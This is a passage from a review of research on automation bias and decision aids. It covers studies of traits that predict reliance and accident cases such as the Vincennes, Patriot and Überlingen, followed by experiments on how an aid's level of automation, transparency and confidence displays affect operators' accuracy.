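Past behaviour may be a better guide than a questionnaire, as Swaroop and colleagues found with their medical puzzles. They also describe work by Buçinca and colleagues on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. People high in this trait made better use of information from an AI system and benefited more from designs that made them think before accepting advice. This is evidence that the trait changes how much a design helps, but not that it changes how much having an aid helps.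 It also suggests that such designs do least for people who are least inclined to think about the advice.

### A gene and wrong advice

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) tested people both with and without an aid, which gives more direct evidence of who benefits. They studied a gene for an enzyme that converts dopamine into noradrenaline. They expected people with low enzyme activity, and so relatively more dopamine, to be better at using working memory to check advice. From 795 people whose DNA they had analysed, they chose 50 with gene variants linked to low activity and 50 with variants linked to high activity.

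Each participant played a military commander. On each trial, they had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and the best friendly unit to attack it. They first worked alone, then with an aid that was always right, and finally with one that was right 80% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances a recommendation was based on.

| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
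|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| – when the advice was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| – when the advice was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Parasuraman and colleagues emphasise the 11-point gap when the advice was wrong, but only one recommendation in five was wrong. Across all trials, the 80% aid raised accuracy by 6.0 points in the low-activity group and 5.1 points in the high-activity group, and the pattern across conditions did not differ significantly between the groups. The high-activity group, which was more prone to automation bias, therefore gained almost as much from the aid as the other group. Right advice raised its accuracy by 8.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1, so the gains and losses would have cancelled out at a reliability of about 47%.

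That break-even point is probably too low. Everyone worked without the aid first, so practice may have raised all the later scores. This would explain why the low-activity group did better with wrong advice (86.5%) than with no advice (83.9%).

The low-activity group also asked to see the distances more than twice as often as the other group when the advice was wrong, but no more often when it was right. Since nothing on the screen marked the wrong recommendations, these people must often have suspected an error before they asked. A general habit of checking does not explain this difference. They may have been better at judging the map, but that fits poorly with their being barely more accurate without the aid.

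Researchers once reported many links between a single gene and a psychological trait, but most did not hold up in larger studies. Those studies typically find that a common genetic variant explains well under 1% of the differences between people. In this experiment, the genetic grouping accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy after wrong advice and 48% of the variation in how often people checked it. Choosing people from the genetic extremes inflates such figures, but 48% is still implausibly high.

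The two groups were similar in age and sex, but Parasuraman and colleagues do not report their ancestry, and differences in ancestry can create misleading links between genes and behaviour. They note that meta-analyses have found only weak and inconsistent links between mental abilities and COMT, another gene that affects dopamine. They also say that their result needs replication, preferably in larger samples, before anyone considers using genes to select operators. Until it is replicated, the result is not good evidence that biology determines who benefits from an aid.

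### How many people a test of temperament needs

Most of these experiments were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. A study has 80% power if it would find a statistically significant result 80% of the time when an effect of a given size is real. For a correlation r, the number of people needed is about

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

For a correlation of 0.2, z is 0.203 and n is 194. The same formula gives the smallest correlation that a study of a given size had an 80% chance of detecting.

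| Study | Sample | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 people | 0.63 |
| Schipani | 24 pairs | 0.55 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 people | 0.39 |
| Lin and colleagues | 101 people | 0.28 |
| Szalma and Taylor | 161 people | 0.22 |

When Brady and colleagues pooled the available studies, the largest average correlation between any of the five personality factors and performance with automation was 0.26. Of the studies in the table, only Szalma and Taylor's had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and only if they analysed all the students together. A result of "no significant difference" from 17 or 48 people is therefore weak evidence that personality has no effect.

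Statistically significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true correlation. In a sample of 48, a correlation must be at least 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.2, every significant estimate in the expected direction would exaggerate it by at least 40%.

Moderation is even harder to detect. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with performance among people who have an aid and no correlation among people who don't. Showing that these correlations differ takes about 385 people in each group, or 770 in all. That is about four times as many as it takes to detect the first correlation alone.

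Testing the same people with and without the aid can reduce this number, but subtracting one imperfect score from another creates a problem of its own. Suppose 20% of the variation in each score is measurement error, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.6. Half the variation in the difference between them is then error. If 30% of the variation in the personality scores is also error, a true correlation of 0.2 between the trait and the aid's benefit would appear as

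0.2 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.12,

and detecting that takes about 560 people. Brady and colleagues complain that many researchers in this field use very short personality questionnaires, sometimes with only ten items for all five traits, and do not report how consistent the answers are.

Testing many traits at once also makes false positives likely. Lin's dissertation covers five traits and three measures of performance (accuracy, dependence and neglected items) on each of two tasks, which makes 30 combinations. It charts three cases in which the mission's demands changed how a trait related to performance. If Lin tested all 30 combinations, the tests were independent and no real effects existed, the chance of at least one significant result would be 79%, and the chance of three or more would be 19%. The findings about conscientiousness may be real, but they need confirmation from a study designed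 to test them alone.

Proving that an aid harms certain people is the hardest task, because such people are rare. In the example at the start of this section, only the most anxious 7% did worse with the aid. A random sample of 161 people would include about 11 of them, and a sample of 48 about three. Researchers could fit a straight line to everyone else's results and see where the aid's estimated effect crossed zero, but that would assume the line stays straight for the most anxious people. It would be better to recruit many very anxious people and measure the aid's effect on them directly.

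### Traits that recur across tasks

Brady and colleagues provide the best overview of the evidence up to 2020. They averaged correlations from experiments in which people worked with automation and, separately, from tests of monitoring and multitasking.

| | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
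| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The figures for neuroticism are almost the same in all three columns. Neurotic people do slightly worse at demanding tasks in general, so doing slightly worse with automation doesn't show that it suits them badly. If the correlation is −0.17 with an aid and −0.16 without one, and scores vary equally in both cases, the aid's benefit falls by only 0.01 standard deviations of performance for each standard deviation of neuroticism. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 0.1 points, compared with 4 points in the example. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different people doing different tasks, and it could miss a real difference in either direction.

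Anxious operators might benefit more than calm ones under pressure. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Byrne and colleagues, which found that people high in neuroticism or agreeableness did much worse under time or social pressure than without it. A good aid can help more when an operator's own judgement suffers that much. But the operator would still have to recognise good advice, and the evidence on momentary distress suggests that some cannot.

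Conscientiousness has a larger average correlation with performance, but the estimate is less certain (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42). The trait seems to help when people have to watch for rare events and to hinder them slightly when they have to do several tasks at once. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may spend too long on details or insist on doing work they could leave to a reliable system. That would fit the behavior of the students who overrode the automation when their drone missions became demanding. It would also mean that conscientiousness protects people from complacency when an aid is poor, but makes them less likely to use a good one.

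The other traits show no consistent pattern. Agreeableness had a small positive correlation with performance (0.15). Agreeable people were less complacent in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but their results varied from task to task in Szalma and Taylor's. Extraversion had an average correlation near zero, with a confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.36, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Openness had no significant relationship with performance. Brady and colleagues also report a positive correlation of 0.31 for proneness to boredom, but they attribute it to the lapses of attention that boredom causes. Such lapses would imply a negative correlation, so the sign may be a mistake.

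Across tasks, conscientious people tend to leave less to automation, and neurotic people tend to feel more stress and perform slightly worse. No one has shown that an aid harms the performance of people who score very high or very low on either trait, but most of these researchers never compared people with and without an aid. Mental abilities predict performance with automation better than personality does. Working memory accounts for about 18% of the variation between people, and conscientiousness for about 7%. An employer choosing operators for a particular aid would probably learn more from a memory test, or from watching candidates use the aid when its advice is sometimes wrong, than from a personality questionnaire.

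## What accidents and operating records show

Accident investigators, unlike experimenters, study decisions people made in real danger. They often have recordings that show to the second what a system displayed and how its operators responded.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew believed.

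| | Aegis recordings | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | A code type open to civilian and military aircraft | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its airway, about 3 nautical miles from the centre | Turning out of the airway to attack |

The military code appeared once, on a separate readout. The sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner's symbol, but the area the readout monitored did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds that area stayed over Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, and the readout probably picked up the code from an aircraft on the ground.

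Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending, although that sailor's own console showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer repeated the report to the captain without looking at their own console, and later said they had trusted colleagues who had been reliable before. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft, and 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

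The three senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The regional commander thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still approaching and ignoring warnings.

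According to the official investigation of the shootdown, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so it gave no identification for the crew to reject. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who present the case as harmful algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The crew misread or overlooked correct altitude data, but they also believed a misleading reading from another electronic display. The case is therefore not clearly one of too much trust in machines or too little.

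A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress had led the sailor to distort the data to fit an expected attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also considered simpler explanations. The sailor might have mixed up the range and altitude figures, or read out the falling range and been misunderstood.

According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. That ship may have been the frigate Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and its gun battle. If so, its distance from the fighting would fit the idea that pressure contributed to the error, but the two ships also had different crews and equipment.

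### A display for conflicting evidence

The investigators recommended a study of stress on modern warships, including whether the Navy could define a psychological profile for people who work in their control rooms. The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which followed in 1990, focused on training and displays.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1997) describe the programme's prototype display in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*. The display rearranged data the ship already had. One panel plotted an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and kept its earlier positions on screen, so officers could see at a glance whether it was climbing or descending. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. Other panels ranked aircraft by urgency and showed when each possible response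 was due.

The designers started from research showing that experienced people often recognise a familiar kind of situation and act on it without comparing many options. When the evidence conflicts, they try to construct an explanation that accounts for it. The designers wanted to help officers do both and notice evidence that did not fit. They left the judgement to the officers because a ship's sensors often cannot establish whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and a computer's verdict would only have hidden that uncertainty.

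Eight teams of experienced naval officers worked through simulated coastal missions, using either their usual displays only or those displays plus the prototype. With the prototype, teams needed significantly fewer exchanges to clarify the situation. They also identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early in the mission and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These results are encouraging, and they come from qualified people doing a realistic task. But teams that take more defensive actions against real threats may not fire less often at harmless aircraft, and eight teams are too few to show whether a display prevents an error as rare as the Vincennes shootdown.

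### The Patriot friendly-fire losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews accepted incorrect classifications from Patriot, a US Army system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft and launches missiles to destroy them. On 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen. Later in the campaign, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

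The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the first crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, were also monitoring up to 50 tracks.

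The Tornado met the criteria for a missile because the designers had made them broad enough to cover many missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had little evidence of its own, so the shootdown was not clearly a case of automation bias. The crew's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which left it with no direct link to headquarters and no wider picture of the airspace. It also lacked the codes for a second type of electronic query. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing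 rules.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, found that the Army already had evidence from a series of tests that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Operators' training relied on rote drills and did not include this information. Hawley therefore warns against putting too much blame on the crews. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing also acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

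American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

Both figures are correct, and together they show how rare real targets were. If Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,600, it would have reported about nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to hesitate over an isolated "missile", though less reason during a heavy attack.

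Neither figure measures how often crews relied too much on the system. Measuring that would require knowing how many wrong classifications they saw, including any they did not fire on. The readiness to fire that killed three airmen also helped the crews engage all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, issues a command to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

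The aircraft were at the same altitude, and the only air traffic controller working in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and a faulty telephone system had distracted him. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes these events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
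| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and its descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes forward again |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
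| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but did not argue further. The investigators thought the captain's authority might have discouraged the others from objecting.

The captain rejected correct advice, but this does not show that he distrusted it because it came from a machine. He had already ordered a descent when the TCAS command arrived. The investigators suggest that he may have had high expectations of air traffic control or reservations about TCAS, or may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite command. They could not determine which was true.

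The captain's manuals gave him some reason for doubt. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when there was no contact with a controller. The crew had completed a TCAS course but had never practised responding to its commands in a simulator.

The right response to TCAS also depends on what the other crew does. The controller's instruction could have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed at its original height, and the TCAS commands could have separated them if both crews had obeyed. The danger arose because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. A rule that everyone follows therefore works better here than each pilot's best guess about whether the controller or TCAS is more accurate.

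Controllers' instructions had conflicted with TCAS before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright) recounts how two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided in January 2001 after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a safety notice prepared for Eurocontrol largely before the Überlingen collision, describes seven incidents, in the first of which a controller's instruction also contradicted a TCAS command.

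### The strike on a school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system supplied by Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, American units with Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

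Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly included Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

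The explanations in the press describe different failures. If an old record was wrong, the software and the people reviewing its output may both have relied on it, so their agreement would have proved little. If officers ignored warnings, it matters who gave them and whether they reached the person approving the strike. To show automation bias, investigators would have to establish what Maven displayed, what other evidence the reviewers had and whether they had time to use it.

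The pace of the campaign does not settle the matter either. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams can review targets at once, and staff may have prepared many of them in advance. Early reports claimed that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, had only seconds to assess each target, but Kahn and colleagues note that this was probably wrong.

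Early official statements can also be wrong. After the Vincennes shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation later showed the plane had been climbing inside the corridor. Until investigators publish comparable evidence about Minab, the strike there cannot count as a demonstrated case of dependence on AI.

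### Why accidents cannot show how common a failure is

Even thorough accident investigations are a poor guide to how often operators rely too much on aids, because investigators rarely examine decisions that ended well. For example, there may be no report when a crew prevents an accident by rejecting an aid's false classification of a friendly aircraft as hostile.

Suppose an aid gives 10,000 recommendations, of which 99% are right. Operators reject 1% of the right ones and accept half of the wrong ones, and each of these mistakes causes an accident. Rejecting right advice would cause 99 accidents, and accepting wrong advice would cause 50. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that rejecting right advice was the main problem, even though operators accepted half of the wrong advice.

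If the aid were right only 90% of the time and operators behaved the same way, 90 accidents would result from rejecting correct advice and 500 from accepting wrong advice. The same reader would now conclude that operators trusted the aid far too much. The mix of accidents therefore depends on the aid's reliability as well as on the operators, and on which mistakes cause enough harm to prompt an investigation.

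Hindsight can also distort how people read accident reports. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more predictable than did people who didn't know. Readers of an accident report know from the first page which display was correct, so they may overestimate how easily the operators could have known.

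The Patriot case shows how this can distort judgement. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waited while a real missile approached might have died. A fair assessment would compare rules, such as firing at once or waiting another 20 seconds, across all tracks that look like missiles. The Army still deserves criticism by that standard, because it knew before the war that Patriot could misclassify targets and could have expected friendly flights to far outnumber enemy missiles.

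The BFU's investigators concluded that the Tupolev captain's decision was understandable from his point of view, even though it contributed directly to the collision.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

A better measure of dependence would count every command, including those followed by a safe landing. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2007) describe such a record in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. They used a ground radar near Boston to receive reports of TCAS commands from passing aircraft, and compared the commands with how the aircraft then moved.

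Only 13% of the pilots responded as the system's designers had assumed, by reacting within five seconds and reaching a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Most of the others moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently. Nearly a quarter moved in the opposite direction.

Compliance was therefore 13%, or about three quarters if late or gentle responses count. Many of these pilots did not follow an aid designed for emergencies, even with only seconds to respond, unlike the operators in some accidents, who trusted a machine too readily.

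But the record does not show how many of these pilots were wrong. Some who moved the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely, though the Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing before the collision. TCAS must also give commands early enough to leave a safety margin, so it sometimes gives them to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. A pilot who ignores such a command may come to no harm but still create a danger if the other crew is following its own.

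Pilots responded inadequately in five of the seven incidents in Law's bulletin and accurately in two, but Eurocontrol chose the incidents to teach a lesson, so they cannot provide a rate of compliance. The Boston figures cover one region and may not apply elsewhere. International rules now also state more clearly that pilots must follow a TCAS command when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A full assessment would report compliance separately for necessary and unnecessary commands, as the car-price experiment did for right and wrong advice.

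### Conditions in the field

Emergency medical workers may receive information that is already wrong, a problem most experiments leave out. In interviews for *From 911 to Hospital*, held in June and July 2025, 19 of 25 American workers described information becoming distorted as it passed from the caller to the dispatcher and then to the crew. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Another described hearing by radio that a patient was unresponsive, then seconds later reading in a note that the patient was having seizures.

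An AI system that took its information from the same call would start with the same errors, even if it had been accurate in tests with clean data. Some dispatch services already use AI to interpret calls or fill gaps. One worker complained that such a program asked only a few very basic questions.

Workers also described tunnel vision, in which they concentrated on the most urgent treatment and missed other information. The paper cites an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues that found a similar pattern among paramedics treating a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklists, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. Crews in that state may follow a familiar instruction correctly without noticing that it does not suit the patient.

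The interviews identified problems that a laboratory might not reproduce, but they do not measure how often those problems occur. Nineteen of 25 people described distorted information, but this does not mean that 76% of calls are wrong. The interviewers also asked for examples of quick decisions under pressure, so people would have recalled difficult calls more readily than routine ones. An ambulance service could estimate the rate by comparing the dispatcher's description of every call with what the crew found on arrival.

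## Designing advice for operators under pressure

Managers cannot remove deadlines or night shifts from emergency work, but they can choose how much an aid does, what it displays and how operators learn to use it. Each choice affects what operators check before they decide.

### How much the aid does

Decision aids range from those that only highlight information to those that act unless the operator vetoes them. An aid that does more saves more time, but operators get less practice at the steps it takes over and may respond more slowly when it fails.

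In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three of these arrangements. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14, supervised a simulated life-support system like the one in the Berlin experiment on sleep loss. One group had an aid that diagnosed each fault, one had an aid that also listed the right actions, one had an aid that carried out those actions once the student approved, and one worked unaided. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

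| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Acts once approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to order the right repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Students whose aid did the repairs approved its diagnoses sooner than the other students did, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. For the most complex faults, they tended to skip the part of the check that required adjusting the system and watching how it responded. After the researchers took the aids away, these students controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had at the start, while the students who had done the repairs themselves had improved.

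The aid's wrong diagnosis misled all three groups about equally, while only 1 of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. But the experiment could have missed a large difference between the aids, because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis and 6 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from 21% to 67%. The pilots in the icing experiment, who had less time and poorer evidence, did worse with wrong commands than with wrong status displays.

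Unaided students ordered the right repair first for about 91% of ordinary faults, and aided students for nearly 100%, a gain of about 9 points. On the fault the aid misdiagnosed, 93% of unaided students were right, compared with 57% of aided ones, a loss of 36 points. At these rates, the aid would have to be right more than about 80% of the time (36/45) to improve overall accuracy.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the five students who had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not report the readings correctly. A design that forces operators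 to click through the evidence may therefore produce a record of careful checking even when operators have checked little.

An air traffic experiment compared two aids that differed more from each other. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked 204 students to prevent simulated aircraft from passing too close to each other. For half the students, the aid highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the rest, the aid changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

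Students with the aid that acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the aid missed. At 510 knots, an aircraft flies about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the 5-mile separation that the students had to maintain. The proportion of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. However, students with the version that highlighted pairs of aircraft intervened more often when aircraft were not in conflict. Some highlighted pairs would have passed each other safely, so students had to judge these near misses for themselves.

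An aid that acts unless vetoed may encourage more checking than one that waits for approval. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) in which people with a veto spent more time checking diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions, and coped better when the aid failed. The veto period had a fixed length, so people could not finish sooner by approving quickly. This difference in time pressure might explain the result, and so might practice. A fixed delay could be useful even in an aid that waits for approval.

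Withholding recommendations may keep operators alert, but it can also make their decisions worse. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles decided faster and more accurately with recommendations than without. People seemed to study background information more closely without a recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations are therefore a reasonable default when the aid is usually right and the operator can check its advice. Operators who may have to take over suddenly should also carry out some of the actions themselves to stay in practice.

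### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Transparency means showing operators an aid's goal, how it reached its advice or its prediction of what will happen next. This could help them find the step where the aid went wrong. It could also make them more likely to agree with the aid, because advice with reasons looks more convincing.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested a display that could help people spot an aid's errors. Students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and showed which conditions, such as rain, the aid had factored in. If the aid had not factored in rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so students could find the mistake by comparing the chart with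 the map.

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their two new experiments with four earlier ones. With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice more often (92% versus 88% in the first new experiment) and decided faster, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. The display improved overall accuracy mainly by reducing disuse, the rejection of correct advice, so it is more valuable for a good aid than for a poor one.

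Designers should not expect explanations to make up for a lack of time. Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of vehicle. The shorter limit made them less accurate and increased their workload. Making the aid more transparent improved their accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm that time pressure caused.

Explaining an aid before work begins takes no time during an emergency. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested such an explanation online with 72 students, who steered a simulated ship to avoid another. The students learned that ships should normally turn right and pass behind. When the aid recommended a turn, it was correct about 87% of the time, and it sometimes recommended turning left. In a 2020 experiment by the same research group, students had often rejected this advice. In the new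 experiment, the aid took the rule into account, and the instructions explained this.

Students followed 61% of correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48% in the 2020 experiment, but elsewhere they give the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean that compliance did not rise. The two earlier figures may cover different sets of trials. Even a real increase might not come from the explanation, because the experiments used different students, and the aid's method and the instructions had also changed. Pharmer and colleagues' conclusions about safety are also inconsistent. In one place they conclude that ships passed at safer distances than before, and in another that the distances were the same.

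Students in the new experiment accepted 72% of right advice to turn and 68% of wrong advice, so they could barely tell good advice from bad, though the explanation may have changed their willingness to comply. Explaining an aid's rules beforehand is easy and probably worthwhile, but this experiment does not show that it helps people catch errors.

### Showing how sure the aid is

With an accurate confidence signal, operators who are short of time can follow advice that is almost certainly right and check the rest. This works only if the signal separates reliable advice from unreliable advice and operators treat the two differently.

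In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the ship aid's confidence as a percentage. This made no significant difference to how often they followed its advice. Students who saw the aid's confidence followed 76% of correct advice and 61% of wrong advice, while the other students followed 75% and 51%.

The confidence figures themselves may be the reason. The aid was right in 58% of the hardest cases, 73% of the moderate ones and all of the easy ones, but the confidence it displayed ranged only from 65% to 80%. A student who saw "77%" could not have known that advice with that figure was always right. Students also followed the aid less on harder problems whether or not they saw its confidence, so the figures may have added little to what they already noticed. Plain labels do not necessarily work better, since *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation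 use* (2024) found no gain in accuracy from showing whether an aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

A trial with professionals had more complicated results. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to check whether photographs of filled medicine bottles showed the right pills. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI system. Fifteen pharmacists saw only the system's verdict on whether the pills matched in colour, shape and markings. The other 15 also saw a chart of the probability it assigned to each possible identification. The researchers selected cases so that the system's advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles and wrong for the other 18.

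| Correct decisions | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice to accept (60 bottles) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right advice to reject (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong advice to accept (2 bottles) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong advice to reject (16 bottles) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The figures without AI are averages for all correctly filled or all misfilled bottles, since there was no advice to divide them by.

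Lester and colleagues conclude that showing pharmacists a confidence chart protected them from wrong advice to accept a misfilled bottle. Each pharmacist judged only two such bottles, giving 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists made 25 correct decisions with the chart and 23 without it, a difference far too small to support the conclusion.

The 22 misfilled bottles that the system correctly rejected are better evidence for the chart, because pharmacists who saw it were more likely to reject them too. But these pharmacists also rejected 5.9% of the correctly filled bottles that the system had told them to accept, compared with 0.8% for pharmacists who saw only verdicts. The chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general, yet they decided between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds faster than those who saw only verdicts, depending on the type of advice.

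Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how common misfilled bottles are. They made up 24% of the bottles in the trial. Suppose that only 1 in 100 bottles is misfilled and that the system's advice is right 98.5% of the time, which is close to its accuracy before the researchers selected cases. If pharmacists responded to each type of advice as they did in the trial, the results for 10,000 bottles would be as follows.

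| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled bottles accepted | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Correct bottles rejected | 535 | 106 | 596 |

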